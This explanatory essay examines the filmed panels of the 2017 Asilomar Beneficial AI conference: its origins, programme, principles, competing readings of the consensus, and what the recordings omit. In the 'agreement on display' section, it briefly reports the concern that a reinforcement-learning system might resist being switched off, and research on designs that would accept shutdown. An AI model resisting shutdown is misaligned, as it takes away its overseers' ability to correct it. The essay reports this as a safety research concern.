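# The filmed panels of the 2017 Beneficial AI conference at Asilomar

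## The 2017 Asilomar meeting and its principles

The Beneficial AI conference was a meeting of AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California, in early January 2017. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based nonprofit, organised it and later posted recordings of most of the main programme, where the speakers agreed. The best-known recording is an hour-long panel on superintelligence with nine people, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The meeting also produced a list of 23 principles for AI research and policy. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the organisers' purpose as discerning the AI community's "shared vision for AI, should it exist", which left open how much the attendees agreed on and how firmly.

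### The terms, and the state of the field

Human-level AI, which the panels also call AGI (artificial general intelligence), means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. No such system existed in 2017. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a slightly more capable system as a long-term goal of some AI researchers. That system would learn with human-like breadth and then surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

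A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skill, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. The definition comes from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership.

The timetable in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel at the Asilomar workshop titled "Recursive self-improvement: fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast if it takes days and slow if it takes years. The usual argument for a fast takeoff relies on recursive self-improvement, in which a system good enough at AI research improves its own design, and the improved version, being better at the research, improves it again. The speed of takeoff depends on how long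 each round takes. Suppose that every round brings a similar gain and that the first takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits inside two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements are made first, ten rounds take more than a thousand years. Much of the dispute over takeoff is about which of these cases is nearer the truth. This matters for safety because a takeoff lasting days would leave people almost no time to notice a mistake and correct it.

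The speakers met in January 2017, before large language models. Ten months earlier, in March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself, and many researchers had expected to wait another decade for such a result. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. So the most recent example of a powerful AI that the speakers could have had in mind was a system built to win a board game and able to do nothing else. When Russell and colleagues listed the field's successes, including speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, they reasonably called them "component tasks".

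### FLI and the Puerto Rico meeting

According to TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles*, five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI held its first AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers admitted no journalists and promised, in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), not to share anyone's talks or statements without permission. They did not announce the event until it was over, according to a LessWrong forum post from the time, *Slides online from The Future of AI*.

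The Puerto Rico programme was the template for Asilomar. It had a session on economics, one on how and when people might create human-level AI, one on law and ethics, and one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", at which Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke. All four sat on the superintelligence panel two years later, as did Hassabis, Stuart Russell and the writer Sam Harris, who also appear in FLI's caption to the 2015 group photograph. For these seven of the nine panellists, the filmed discussion continued one that had begun in private in 2015.

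Two things came out of Puerto Rico. One was an open letter calling for research on AI that is robust and beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge counted over 70 expert signatories on 11 January 2015, in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 8,000. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the longer document behind the letter with input from those who had attended. They divided the technical work into four problems:

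- verification, or proving that a system has the properties its designers specified;
- validity, or making sure that a system that meets its specification does not still do something unwanted;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, or keeping the ability to put a system right once it is running.

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can endlessly empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt.

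The document's claim about human-level AI was much weaker than a forecast. Russell and colleagues granted that researchers' estimates of the chance of success varied widely, and argued only that few would confidently call it negligible. They wrote that this was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A sceptic could sign this without conceding much. The long list of signatories is therefore good evidence that researchers thought safety work was worth some money, but weak evidence of what they expected to happen.

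The other result was funding. In the FLI announcement *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) reported that Musk had committed $10 million after seeing how many leading researchers endorsed the letter. "I agree with them," he said of their view that AI safety was important. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million in the first round. By FLI's account, then, a public show of agreement had already persuaded a donor to give, and the organisers knew this when they went to Asilomar.

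### Why Asilomar

Asilomar had hosted an earlier debate about the risks of a new technology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried about what might escape from the laboratory. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that on 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, and linking the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar for four days to decide how to lift the moratorium. According to Michigan Public (2025), the lawyers warned that less well-informed people would step in if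 the scientists did not take the lead in being careful. The scientists agreed to resume the work behind physical and biological barriers, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made those barriers a condition of funding.

Asilomar has since become shorthand for scientists regulating themselves before anyone forces them to. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice of venue for the AI meeting "no coincidence". The inference is reasonable, but FLI's organisers did not mention the 1975 meeting on the conference page or in their account of how they drafted the principles. The people around FLI certainly knew of the precedent. Katja Grace, who attended both of FLI's meetings, wrote a 67-page study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, to check whether the familiar success story was true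 and what lessons it might hold for AI.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, question whether the 1975 meeting is a good precedent. They point out that its veterans held a follow-up twenty-five years later and concluded that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had by then undermined the case for scientists governing themselves. The 2017 programme included executives of Google, Facebook, IBM and Baidu from the start. Blue and Hogan also object to the model in principle, because it lets the developers of a technology define its risks and leaves the public to react. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* notes that the biologists agreed on which experiments were hazardous and how to limit them, while the AI meeting had produced only principles. The biologists also had an existing technique to assess and a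 public funder able to enforce their agreement, both of which were lacking for superintelligence.

### The programme

FLI opened the event with a workshop from 3 to 5 January, where its grant recipients reported on their projects in value learning (getting a machine to infer what people want), verification, control, governance and education. The workshop also had a "red-team" panel on what could go wrong with AGI, whose speakers included Dario Amodei of OpenAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. The main conference opened with a reception on the evening of 5 January and ran until lunch on the 8th.

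Friday the 6th began with keynotes on progress since Puerto Rico. The afternoon covered economics, with one panel on how AI automates and augments work and another on what that means for society. Saturday morning's sessions were about whether, when and how human-level AI would happen, and what obstacles remained. Saturday afternoon was about superintelligence, with the nine-person panel and a second panel on technical research that might improve the odds of a good outcome. On Sunday, three panels covered policy, law and ethics. Between the morning and afternoon sessions on Friday and Saturday, participants split into small groups, some of which worked on the draft principles.

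The wording of the Saturday questions affects how to read the answers. The morning question was whether human-level AI would come at all. The question for the famous afternoon panel assumed that it would: "If we succeed in building human-level AGI, then what are likely outcomes?" A speaker could answer that at length without saying whether he thought success was likely.

Conn names about 155 attendees, including those who missed the group photograph. Blue and Hogan write of over 1,000 participants, which is hard to reconcile with Conn's list. Their figure may come from the number of people who later signed the principles.

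### The speakers and their posts

Several of the people on film now hold quite different positions, and it is easy to interpret what they said in light of their later roles. The table below lists the posts they held at the time, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees*, a booklet of biographies for the meeting. The last column gives their places on the main programme.

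| Speaker | Post in January 2017 | Main programme |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla; co-founder of OpenAI | Superintelligence panel |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive of DeepMind | Talk and panel on human-level AI; superintelligence panel |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind, machine learning researcher | Talk on superintelligence; technical research panel |
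| Dario Amodei | Research scientist at OpenAI | Technical research panel |
| Sam Altman | President of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups; co-founder of OpenAI | Panel on AI and law |
| Yann LeCun | Director of AI research at Facebook; professor at New York University | Talk and panel on human-level AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at Montréal, head of its institute for learning algorithms | Opening keynote; panel on human-level AI |
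| Stuart Russell | Professor at Berkeley, director of its Center for Human-Compatible AI | Opening keynote; superintelligence panel |
| Nick Bostrom | Professor at Oxford, director of the Future of Humanity Institute | Talk on superintelligence; superintelligence panel |
| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype; co-founder of FLI and CSER | Talk on superintelligence; superintelligence panel |

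DeepMind already belonged to Google. OpenAI was a nonprofit lab little more than a year old, and Anthropic, which Amodei now leads, did not yet exist. Among those present, Amodei was then best known as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on the practical ways learning systems go wrong. The other four superintelligence panelists were Selman, Harris, the philosopher David Chalmers of New York University, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, by then a director of engineering at Google.

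Of the nine panellists, Russell and Selman served on the conference's scientific organising committee, and Musk and Tallinn were among its sponsors. Hassabis was the only one who ran a laboratory that aimed to build human-level AI, although Musk had helped to found another. Most of the panellists had already decided that superintelligence was worth discussing, so their agreement is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

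### The Principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 items in three groups. Items 1 to 5 concern research, and the fifth calls for teams to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Items 6 to 18 concern ethics and values. They include privacy, the auditing of automated court decisions, value alignment (designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals match human values) and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Items 19 to 23 concern longer-term issues. Item 19 advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become, because there is no consensus, and item 23 says that superintelligence should serve all humanity rather than one state or organisation. FLI drafted the list before the meeting, revised it there, kept the items that at least 90% of participants supported, and then opened it for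 signature. CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January, and FLI's counter has since reached 5,720. Signing is voluntary, and the text provides no means of enforcement.

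## Three readings of what the recordings show

By the end of February 2017, attendees had described the Asilomar meeting in three ways that are hard to reconcile. The organisers, in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), recalled a "palpable sense of shared mission". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the meeting had made researchers look more united than they perhaps were. Stilgoe and Maynard (2017), in *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, called the principles "Motherhood and Apple Pie" and wanted many more people to take part in the discussion. Maynard had attended the meeting. The recordings can therefore be read as showing real agreement, apparent agreement, or agreement that matters less than who invited the participants.

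### A community that agreed

FLI said it wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, and its organisers came away believing that it did. They described it loosely as the view that a major change was coming, "over unknown timescales but across every segment of society", and that the people building AI had a responsibility to shape it. People could accept that whether they expected human-level AI in ten years or two hundred.

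Even this was a change of mind for some researchers. In *Bart Selman Interview*, Conn (2017) asked Selman, the Cornell computer scientist on the superintelligence panel, what had stood out. He said that he had always thought of AI as an academic discipline with no direct effect on society, and that this was now changing fast. Compared with Puerto Rico two years earlier, he saw "much more agreement among the participants and panelists" about the importance of safety, the risks, and the responsibility of researchers and of companies with large AI projects. But he said opinions still varied widely on when superhuman AI would emerge and how broad its abilities would be, and people who accepted the need for value alignment disagreed about how to achieve it. He argued that some part of the field should study the risk because it was "not zero" and the damage could be very great. Selman had helped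 to organise the meeting and had reason to think well of it, so his volunteering these disagreements makes his account easier to believe.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, reviews the community's activism from 2013 to 2019, which he defines as anything from framing an issue or founding a research centre to boycotts and strikes. He lists the Asilomar conference and its principles among the community's achievements in ethics and safety, after the Puerto Rico letter, and notes that more than a dozen sets of principles from other groups followed.

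To explain the successes, Belfield uses the idea of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards for judging claims, and a policy they want to see adopted. Nuclear strategists played this part in the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Political scientists have found that such a group is more likely to persuade governments under certain conditions:

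- the issue is uncertain and prominent;
- the experts have access to the people who decide;
- the field has respected data, and its aims are compatible with existing institutions;
- the experts get in early, or while the questions are still technical;
- they are credible, and more united than their opponents.

Asilomar fits this description well. Heads of laboratories attended, few governments had a settled policy on AI, and the participants left with a public list of aims. Under the last condition, the experts do not have to agree on everything, or very deeply, as long as they are more coherent than their opponents.

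Belfield adds that AI researchers were scarce and hard to replace, which gave them power over their employers. He quotes Hassabis's 2019 advice to researchers to "vote with their feet". Some used that power in April 2018, when 50 people pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected weapons project. The university soon clarified that it would not do such work. The same month, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield does not trace either episode to Asilomar, and military contracts are a very different issue from superintelligence. But the episodes show that people in this community sometimes acted on their public statements even when doing so was against their own interests.

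Belfield's case has weaknesses. Other groups published principles after Asilomar, but this does not show that they did so because of it. He writes that several thousand AI researchers signed the principles, but an undated tally by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other signatories, so about two-thirds came from outside the field. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose three co-founders all spoke at the meeting and whose executive director had publicly congratulated FLI on its leadership. He was assessing a movement he belonged to, though he was not complacent about it. He thought a larger generation of researchers, who had not spent years at the same small conferences, might be less cohesive, and he left open whether the unity would last.

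### Agreement on display

Alexander gave the rival account the month after the meeting, in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*. He called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". He reported that one of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on the subject. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his study of AI safety from his professor and later learned that the professor was studying it in secret too. Alexander does not name the speaker because the conference discouraged accounts of who had said what.

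The two of them already agreed, but neither knew the other's view or could learn it without the risk of speaking first. As Alexander describes it, the conference removed that risk in stages. It spent several days on subjects such as autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with one afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so a researcher could attend without seeming to endorse anything strange. He joked that people could say they had come to hear about the unemployed Go players, and had listened to Musk only because they happened to be in the area. Because it was safe to attend, very prestigious researchers came, including many who had been publicly sceptical about superintelligence. They heard other prestigious people call for an end to the taboo, and they heard the applause. After that, people talked about the lucrative grants they had won for safety work, which suggested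 that a researcher could make a career of it.

The sceptics are essential to this because people learn little from applause at a gathering of believers. When well-known doubters are present and don't object, the rest of the audience can take their silence as agreement, although a guest may keep quiet out of politeness or boredom.

A made-up case shows how the effect can occur even when people misjudge their colleagues' views. Ten researchers share a department, and six of them privately think safety research is worthwhile. Each will say so only if he believes that at least half of the ten would back him. If everyone guesses that only two would, all six keep quiet, and their silence seems to confirm the guess. Then all ten attend a talk where a famous colleague defends the subject to loud applause, and everyone raises the guess to eight. The six start to speak openly, and the other four don't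 object because they think they are outnumbered eight to two. The guess of eight was wrong, but it changed what people did, and it would have done so even if only three of the ten had privately agreed.

Alexander concluded that the meeting "did a great job of creating common knowledge" of a consensus on the value of alignment work, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". The joke depends on the technical meaning of common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Nobody can know something false, so if the researchers did not agree, they can have acquired only a shared belief that they did.

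He nevertheless called the effort "wildly successful", and his account of the research helps to explain why. A program trained by reinforcement learning learns to act in whatever way earns the most reward, so a capable one might have a reason to resist being switched off. Technical people at the meeting were discussing systems that would instead treat the reward as evidence about a goal they understood imperfectly. Such a system might accept being switched off, on the assumption that the person at the switch understood the goal better. According to Slate Star Codex, the researchers thought this possible but expected it to require rethinking reinforcement learning from the ground up. If they were right, the work has to start early so that the field can build on it. On that view, it would be a mistake to wait for real agreement, and an exaggerated impression of agreement could do good if it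 got people started.

This is the testimony of one attendee, who wanted the field to grow. He questioned only whether researchers really agreed that alignment research was valuable, which is a narrower doubt than people may remember. He did not say that the speakers were insincere.

Some evidence on that proposition appeared within months, in a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex in June 2017. They had approached 1,634 researchers from major AI conferences and received 352 replies. They asked whether Stuart Russell's argument about the danger of advanced AI with the wrong goals pointed to an important problem. About 70% said it was at least moderately important, though only 5% put it among the most important in the field. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems, and about 8% thought it more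 valuable. When asked about society's priorities, 47% wanted more emphasis on AI safety research and 11% wanted less.

Most of those who replied thought the problem was real, but most did not think it should take priority over other work yet. Applause from people who thought the problem was real could easily be mistaken for a desire to drop everything and work on it. Only about one in five of the researchers replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to do so, in which case support in the wider field was weaker than these figures suggest.

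### Experts governing themselves

The speakers' sincerity is secondary for Blue and Hogan. On their argument, even a sincere consensus among invited experts would be a poor basis for deciding what a society does with a technology.

Blue and Hogan base their argument on a reading of the 1975 meeting, which scientists remember as a success because laboratories became safer and they avoided strict government regulation. Paul Berg, who led the meeting, credited its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Blue and Hogan fault this focus because, once experts had defined the problem as one of containment, there was little room to ask who would profit from the technology or whether people wanted it. Those questions came back in the 1990s with genetically modified food, when scientists' assurances about containment failed to satisfy a public worried largely about commercial,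 ethical and social issues. The charge in their title that the model gets democracy wrong comes from the scholar Ben Hurlbut. He thinks people should decide together what they want from a technology, and those who stand to profit from it should not be the only ones to shape it.

They then make three claims about how the Asilomar process shaped AI's "publicity", roughly the terms on which the public gets to discuss AI. First, they argue that FLI used the process to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority. They say this drew attention away from harms that automated systems were already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination, and from the companies responsible. The biologists of 1975 had discussed laboratory hazards they understood, whereas the AI meeting discussed "abstract and largely unknown future dangers".

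They also claim that the process kept the public out. FLI published the proceedings and the principles, but only its guests took part in the discussion. Blue and Hogan name six scholars of AI's social effects who they say were conspicuously absent, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker.

They also claim that the process strengthened industry's control over the rules. Publicly funded scientists ran the 1975 meeting, while wealthy people and technology institutions with a financial interest in AI coordinated the one in 2017. They quote Berg, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists begin to dominate research "it will simply be too late" for scientists and the public to settle the rules together. This is the hardest part of their article to dismiss, because Berg was stating the limits of a model he was defending. But the contrast with 1975 is less sharp than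 they suggest. By their own account, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had published the first successful cloning experiment in 1973 and later received the patent that launched the biotechnology industry, so commercial interests were close to the research then too.

Other critics have made related complaints. Garbowski's *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes the signers as leading scholars of transhumanism (the movement to enhance human beings through technology) and representatives of high-tech companies. That description fits Bostrom and Kurzweil better than it fits most of the signers. Bill Hibbard, who had been a guest at Puerto Rico but not at Asilomar, wrote in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that he or either of two co-authors could have argued for a strong transparency principle if FLI had invited them.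 Nobody can say whether they would have succeeded, but the guest list may have affected the text in this way.

The best reply to Blue and Hogan starts with who attended. Conn lists Whittaker in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic of the industry, spoke on the panel on AI and law, and the policy panel included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Blue and Hogan also mention the absence of human-rights organisations such as the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded only in 2021. The distant future did not dominate the programme either. One of the main conference's five half-day sessions was about superintelligence, and only five of the 23 principles concern longer-term issues.

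This corrects the article but does not refute its argument. Whittaker was not on the main programme, and the policy panels were on the last morning, after the small groups had discussed the draft principles. The Future of Life Institute itself describes its conferences as "invite-only". A critic who accepts an invitation can object to the agenda, but only after someone else has written it.

Defenders can also reply that not all the participants claimed the right to decide. Selman told Conn that policymakers and the public would ultimately have to settle questions such as how much data people share, and that the experts' job was to bring those questions to wider attention. The position of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also moved toward that of the critics. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in September 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there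 is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Defenders can cite this as proof that FLI never wanted to leave the matter to experts, but Blue and Hogan could just as fairly call it a late concession.

### What divides the readings

Parts of all three accounts could be true at once. Researchers may have sincerely agreed on something modest, appeared to agree on more, and been the wrong people to settle the matter. How much weight each account deserves depends on four questions.

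Belfield writes of an AI community with a strong shared culture, but Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the conference and signed its principles, said that "there is no AI community" in an interview with FLI published in April 2017 (Conn 2017, *Patrick Lin Interview*). He saw a mix of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no common training, licence or code of ethics. If he is right, the film could not have shown the community's vision, whoever was invited, and the recordings are evidence only of what the people in them thought.

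As with the Puerto Rico letter, people could sign the Asilomar principles without conceding much. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed them and said he agreed with the one against strong assumptions about the limits of AI. But he told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. His signature is good evidence that he accepted the principle as worded, but no evidence that he accepted what a casual reader might infer from it. FLI published his objection alongside the praise, which an organiser determined to exaggerate the agreement would hardly have done.

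The wording also made the principles easy to agree with. Selman recalled that his lunch group greeted most of them with "well of course this sounds good". Alexander called most of them "generic platitudes", and GeekWire, reporting on the list that January, described them as "common-sense cautions". Lin asked who could object to the principle on safety, but also asked what "beneficial" meant and for whom, since a policy that benefits most people may hurt some. People could sincerely agree on a principle and still disagree about the first hard case. Alexander heard that at some of the other tables people "did everything short of come to blows", so some disagreements surfaced even at the time, despite the general wording.

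The speakers on film often hedge their agreement with a condition, a qualifier or a joke, or by changing the subject, so it is hard to tell how firmly they are committed. A hedge may be honest uncertainty or a polite way of saying no, and the two can look identical on a recording. A better test is whether the speaker names something he would give up, such as a product launch or a lead over a rival. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers. Those workers gave up a job over their opinion, while a panellist can agree that safety is important without giving up anything.

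Later conduct offers a partial test of these readings. If the agreement was real, the people who ran laboratories should have acted on it even when it conflicted with their commercial interests. If it was mostly display, they should have followed those interests once the panels were over. Blue and Hogan would expect the companies to go on writing their own rules in either case. Conduct is imperfect evidence of what someone believed in 2017, though, because people change their minds and competition can keep them from acting on sincere intentions. Alexander wrote in his Slate Star Codex notes that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to arrive gains a large advantage, both will probably skip the safety testing, and they may do so even if each sincerely wishes that neither would.

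## Who was filmed, on what terms, and what is missing

About fifty people, roughly a third of those who attended, speak in the recordings that FLI posted from Asilomar. They spoke in plenary sessions, knowing that colleagues, rivals and funders were in the room, and each could decide whether their recording would be made public. There are no published recordings of the small groups, the meals or the two-day workshop before the main conference. The recordings are therefore good evidence of what particular people would say in public in January 2017, but much weaker evidence of what the attendees as a whole thought.

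### The FrieNDA and the reporting policy

On the conference page, Conn says FLI was "honoring the FrieNDA" by posting videos and slides only with the speaker's approval. The word combines "friend" and NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Mythos One, a software project with no apparent connection to FLI, describes a FrieNDA as a "nod-to-sign" agreement that relies on trust between friends. Under such an agreement, anyone who wants to pass on what they heard asks the person who said it. Conn does not set out FLI's own terms, so it is unclear what the guests agreed to or when the speakers learned that FLI hoped to post videos of them.

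FLI had made a similar promise in Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) called it "Chatham House Rules", although the usual rule is looser and lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Most speakers later chose to post their talks.

A right of approval can make speakers franker, because they can withhold a recording they regret. But those recordings are then the most likely to go unpublished, leaving the public with the more cautious talks. The risk is greater for panels, because one unhappy participant might ask FLI to cut or withhold a discussion in which eight others had spoken. Conn mentions that FLI was still editing the videos, which may have meant only trimming the ends.

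The right to withhold footage probably removed little of the main programme. Conn expected to post "almost everything", and nearly all of the programme did go online. Being filmed may have had a larger effect on what people chose to say. Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, sat on one panel, and Kent Walker of Google sat on another. Investors, regulators and competitors could watch the videos, and an executive who expected that would have reason to choose his words carefully, even if he could withhold footage later.

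Comparing Musk's private and public remarks gives a rough check on whether an audience made him more guarded. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes a private dinner in November 2014 at which Zuckerberg and others from Facebook tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. By LeCun's account, Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Three months earlier he had written on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His public warning was at least as strong as his private one, so he does not seem to have held back in public. But Musk is unusually outspoken, so we can't safely assume the same of the other speakers.

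A separate policy barred reporting who had said what. Alexander explained on Slate Star Codex that it was meant to keep people from worrying about how others might report them. He followed it even when he had only praise to give, and left out the name of the Harvard professor he admired who moderated his lunch table. His readers tried to identify the professor in the comments using FLI's booklet of biographies. One of them wondered what the secrecy was for, since most attendees would know anyway.

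The policy probably made people franker off camera, but it also left those conversations with the poorest record. Alexander could report that some tables nearly came to blows over the principles, but not who was arguing or which principle had upset them. The films give names and exact words that anyone can check, so people who rely mainly on checkable evidence will tend to see more agreement than there was.

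### Sessions with and without a video

Conn's schedule has a video link for each of the main conference's eight panels and for at least a dozen talks. The table groups the sessions by whether they have a link.

| Part of the programme | With a video link | Without a video link |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 January | Tegmark's welcome; talks by Bengio, Krakovna, Russell, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo and the roboticist Daniela Rus; panels on AI at work and on the economy; a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman | Small groups |
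| Saturday 7 January | Talks by Hassabis, Kurzweil, LeCun, Bostrom and Tallinn; panels on human-level AI, superintelligence and technical research | Shane Legg's talk on superintelligence; small groups |
| Sunday 8 January | A talk by the lawyer Matt Scherer; panels on policy, law and ethics | A talk by Heather Roff, who studies autonomous weapons |
| Workshop, 4 and 5 January | None | All talks, all eight panels and the small groups |

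A missing video link does not show that a speaker refused to be filmed. None of the workshop's panels or its more than thirty talks has a video, and it is much more likely that FLI never filmed the workshop than that every speaker separately refused. About four in five of the talks also have slides or another link beside them, and people who objected to publicity would probably not have shared their slides.

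The absence of Legg's talk is harder to explain, because FLI posted the other two talks from the same session. He or DeepMind may have withheld it, the recording may have failed, or he may have discussed unpublished work. The schedule lists no reason for the absence of his talk or Roff's. Both were filmed on panels, Legg on technical research and Roff on policy, and Roff also shared the slides from her workshop talk.

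The gap matters more in Legg's case because he was the only one of the session's three speakers who worked at a laboratory trying to build human-level AI. The two surviving talks are by Bostrom, a philosopher, and Tallinn, who funded research on the risks of AI. Hassabis could speak for DeepMind on the panel that followed, but he shared an hour with eight other people.

The workshop panels covered some of the questions most likely to divide the participants. One panel, "Will we ever build human-level AI?", consisted of Selman, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. Seven researchers, including Selman and Grace, then discussed whether takeoff would be fast or slow, or would not happen at all.

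The panel on what could go wrong with AGI met the next morning. It was called a "red-team" panel, after groups assigned to attack a plan and find its weaknesses. Amodei sat on it with Eric Drexler (a nanotechnology pioneer then at Oxford), Jan Leike of DeepMind, Percy Liang of Stanford and Yudkowsky. They may well have spoken more bluntly than the nine people on the famous panel, since they were specialists asked to find faults in front of other specialists, but nobody can check this without a recording.

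The panel was Yudkowsky's only listed appearance at either event, so he is missing from the posted sessions. He was one of the people who had argued longest that superintelligence could be catastrophic. MIRI's only speaker on film is Nate Soares, who sat on the technical research panel. Paul Christiano of OpenAI gave two talks at the workshop but is also missing from the posted sessions.

Slides cover some of what is missing. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford, summarised its members' contributions afterwards and linked to slides by Owain Evans. Evans spoke about how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour when they are ignorant of important facts or act inconsistently. The slides give his argument but not the questions and answers that followed. There are no slides for the discussions on takeoff and on what could go wrong.

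The footage of the main conference also leaves out the small groups, which took up four of its nineteen scheduled working hours. Some of these groups discussed the draft principles, so anyone who wants to know how participants reacted to a particular wording has to rely on what participants wrote or told interviewers later.

### Who was on stage

All nine members of the superintelligence panel were men, as was its moderator, Tegmark. Women had eight of the 49 places across the main conference's eight panels, and three of those places were on the ethics panel.

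Many of the speakers had also given money to FLI or received it. Musk and Tallinn were among the meeting's five sponsors, and Musk had paid for most of FLI's grants programme. Russell, Selman and Bostrom had spoken at the workshop as winners of those grants. All five were on the nine-person superintelligence panel, and its moderator was one of FLI's founders. Five more grant winners sat on the other filmed panels.

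The other three sponsors were Open Philanthropy, the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, and Alexander Tamas. Tamas also funded Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* lists Stuart Armstrong as holding a fellowship there in Tamas's name, and Drexler and Evans as members of an AI research initiative there named after him.

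None of this shows that anyone changed his views to please a donor. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before FLI had any of Musk's money to give away, and Metz reproduces a tweet from that August in which Musk recommended the book. In this case Musk seems to have given money because of the argument. But FLI had already supported several of these people because it thought their work important before it chose them to speak, so their agreement that the subject mattered was partly a result of how they were selected.

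People from Google, Alphabet or DeepMind sat on six of the eight panels, all except policy and ethics. This gives some support to Blue and Hogan's complaint about the influence of industry, although the two panels without Google focused most on what the rules should be.

Very few attendees came from China or Russia. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that most were Americans and Europeans, some of them well connected in their own governments. They realised that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, who might help to defuse an arms race, and he asked readers who had such contacts to get in touch. The filmed panelist who came closest to representing China was Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, who also taught at Stanford. He was on the panel about work, not the one about policy. Even if everyone on film had agreed to avoid a race, many of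 the people whose cooperation was needed would not have been part of the agreement.

FLI invited sceptics, filmed them and posted the video, so it evidently did not want only agreement. LeCun, who had been on Facebook's side of the argument at the 2014 dinner, gave a talk on Saturday morning and then joined the panel on human-level AI. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, sat on the same panel.

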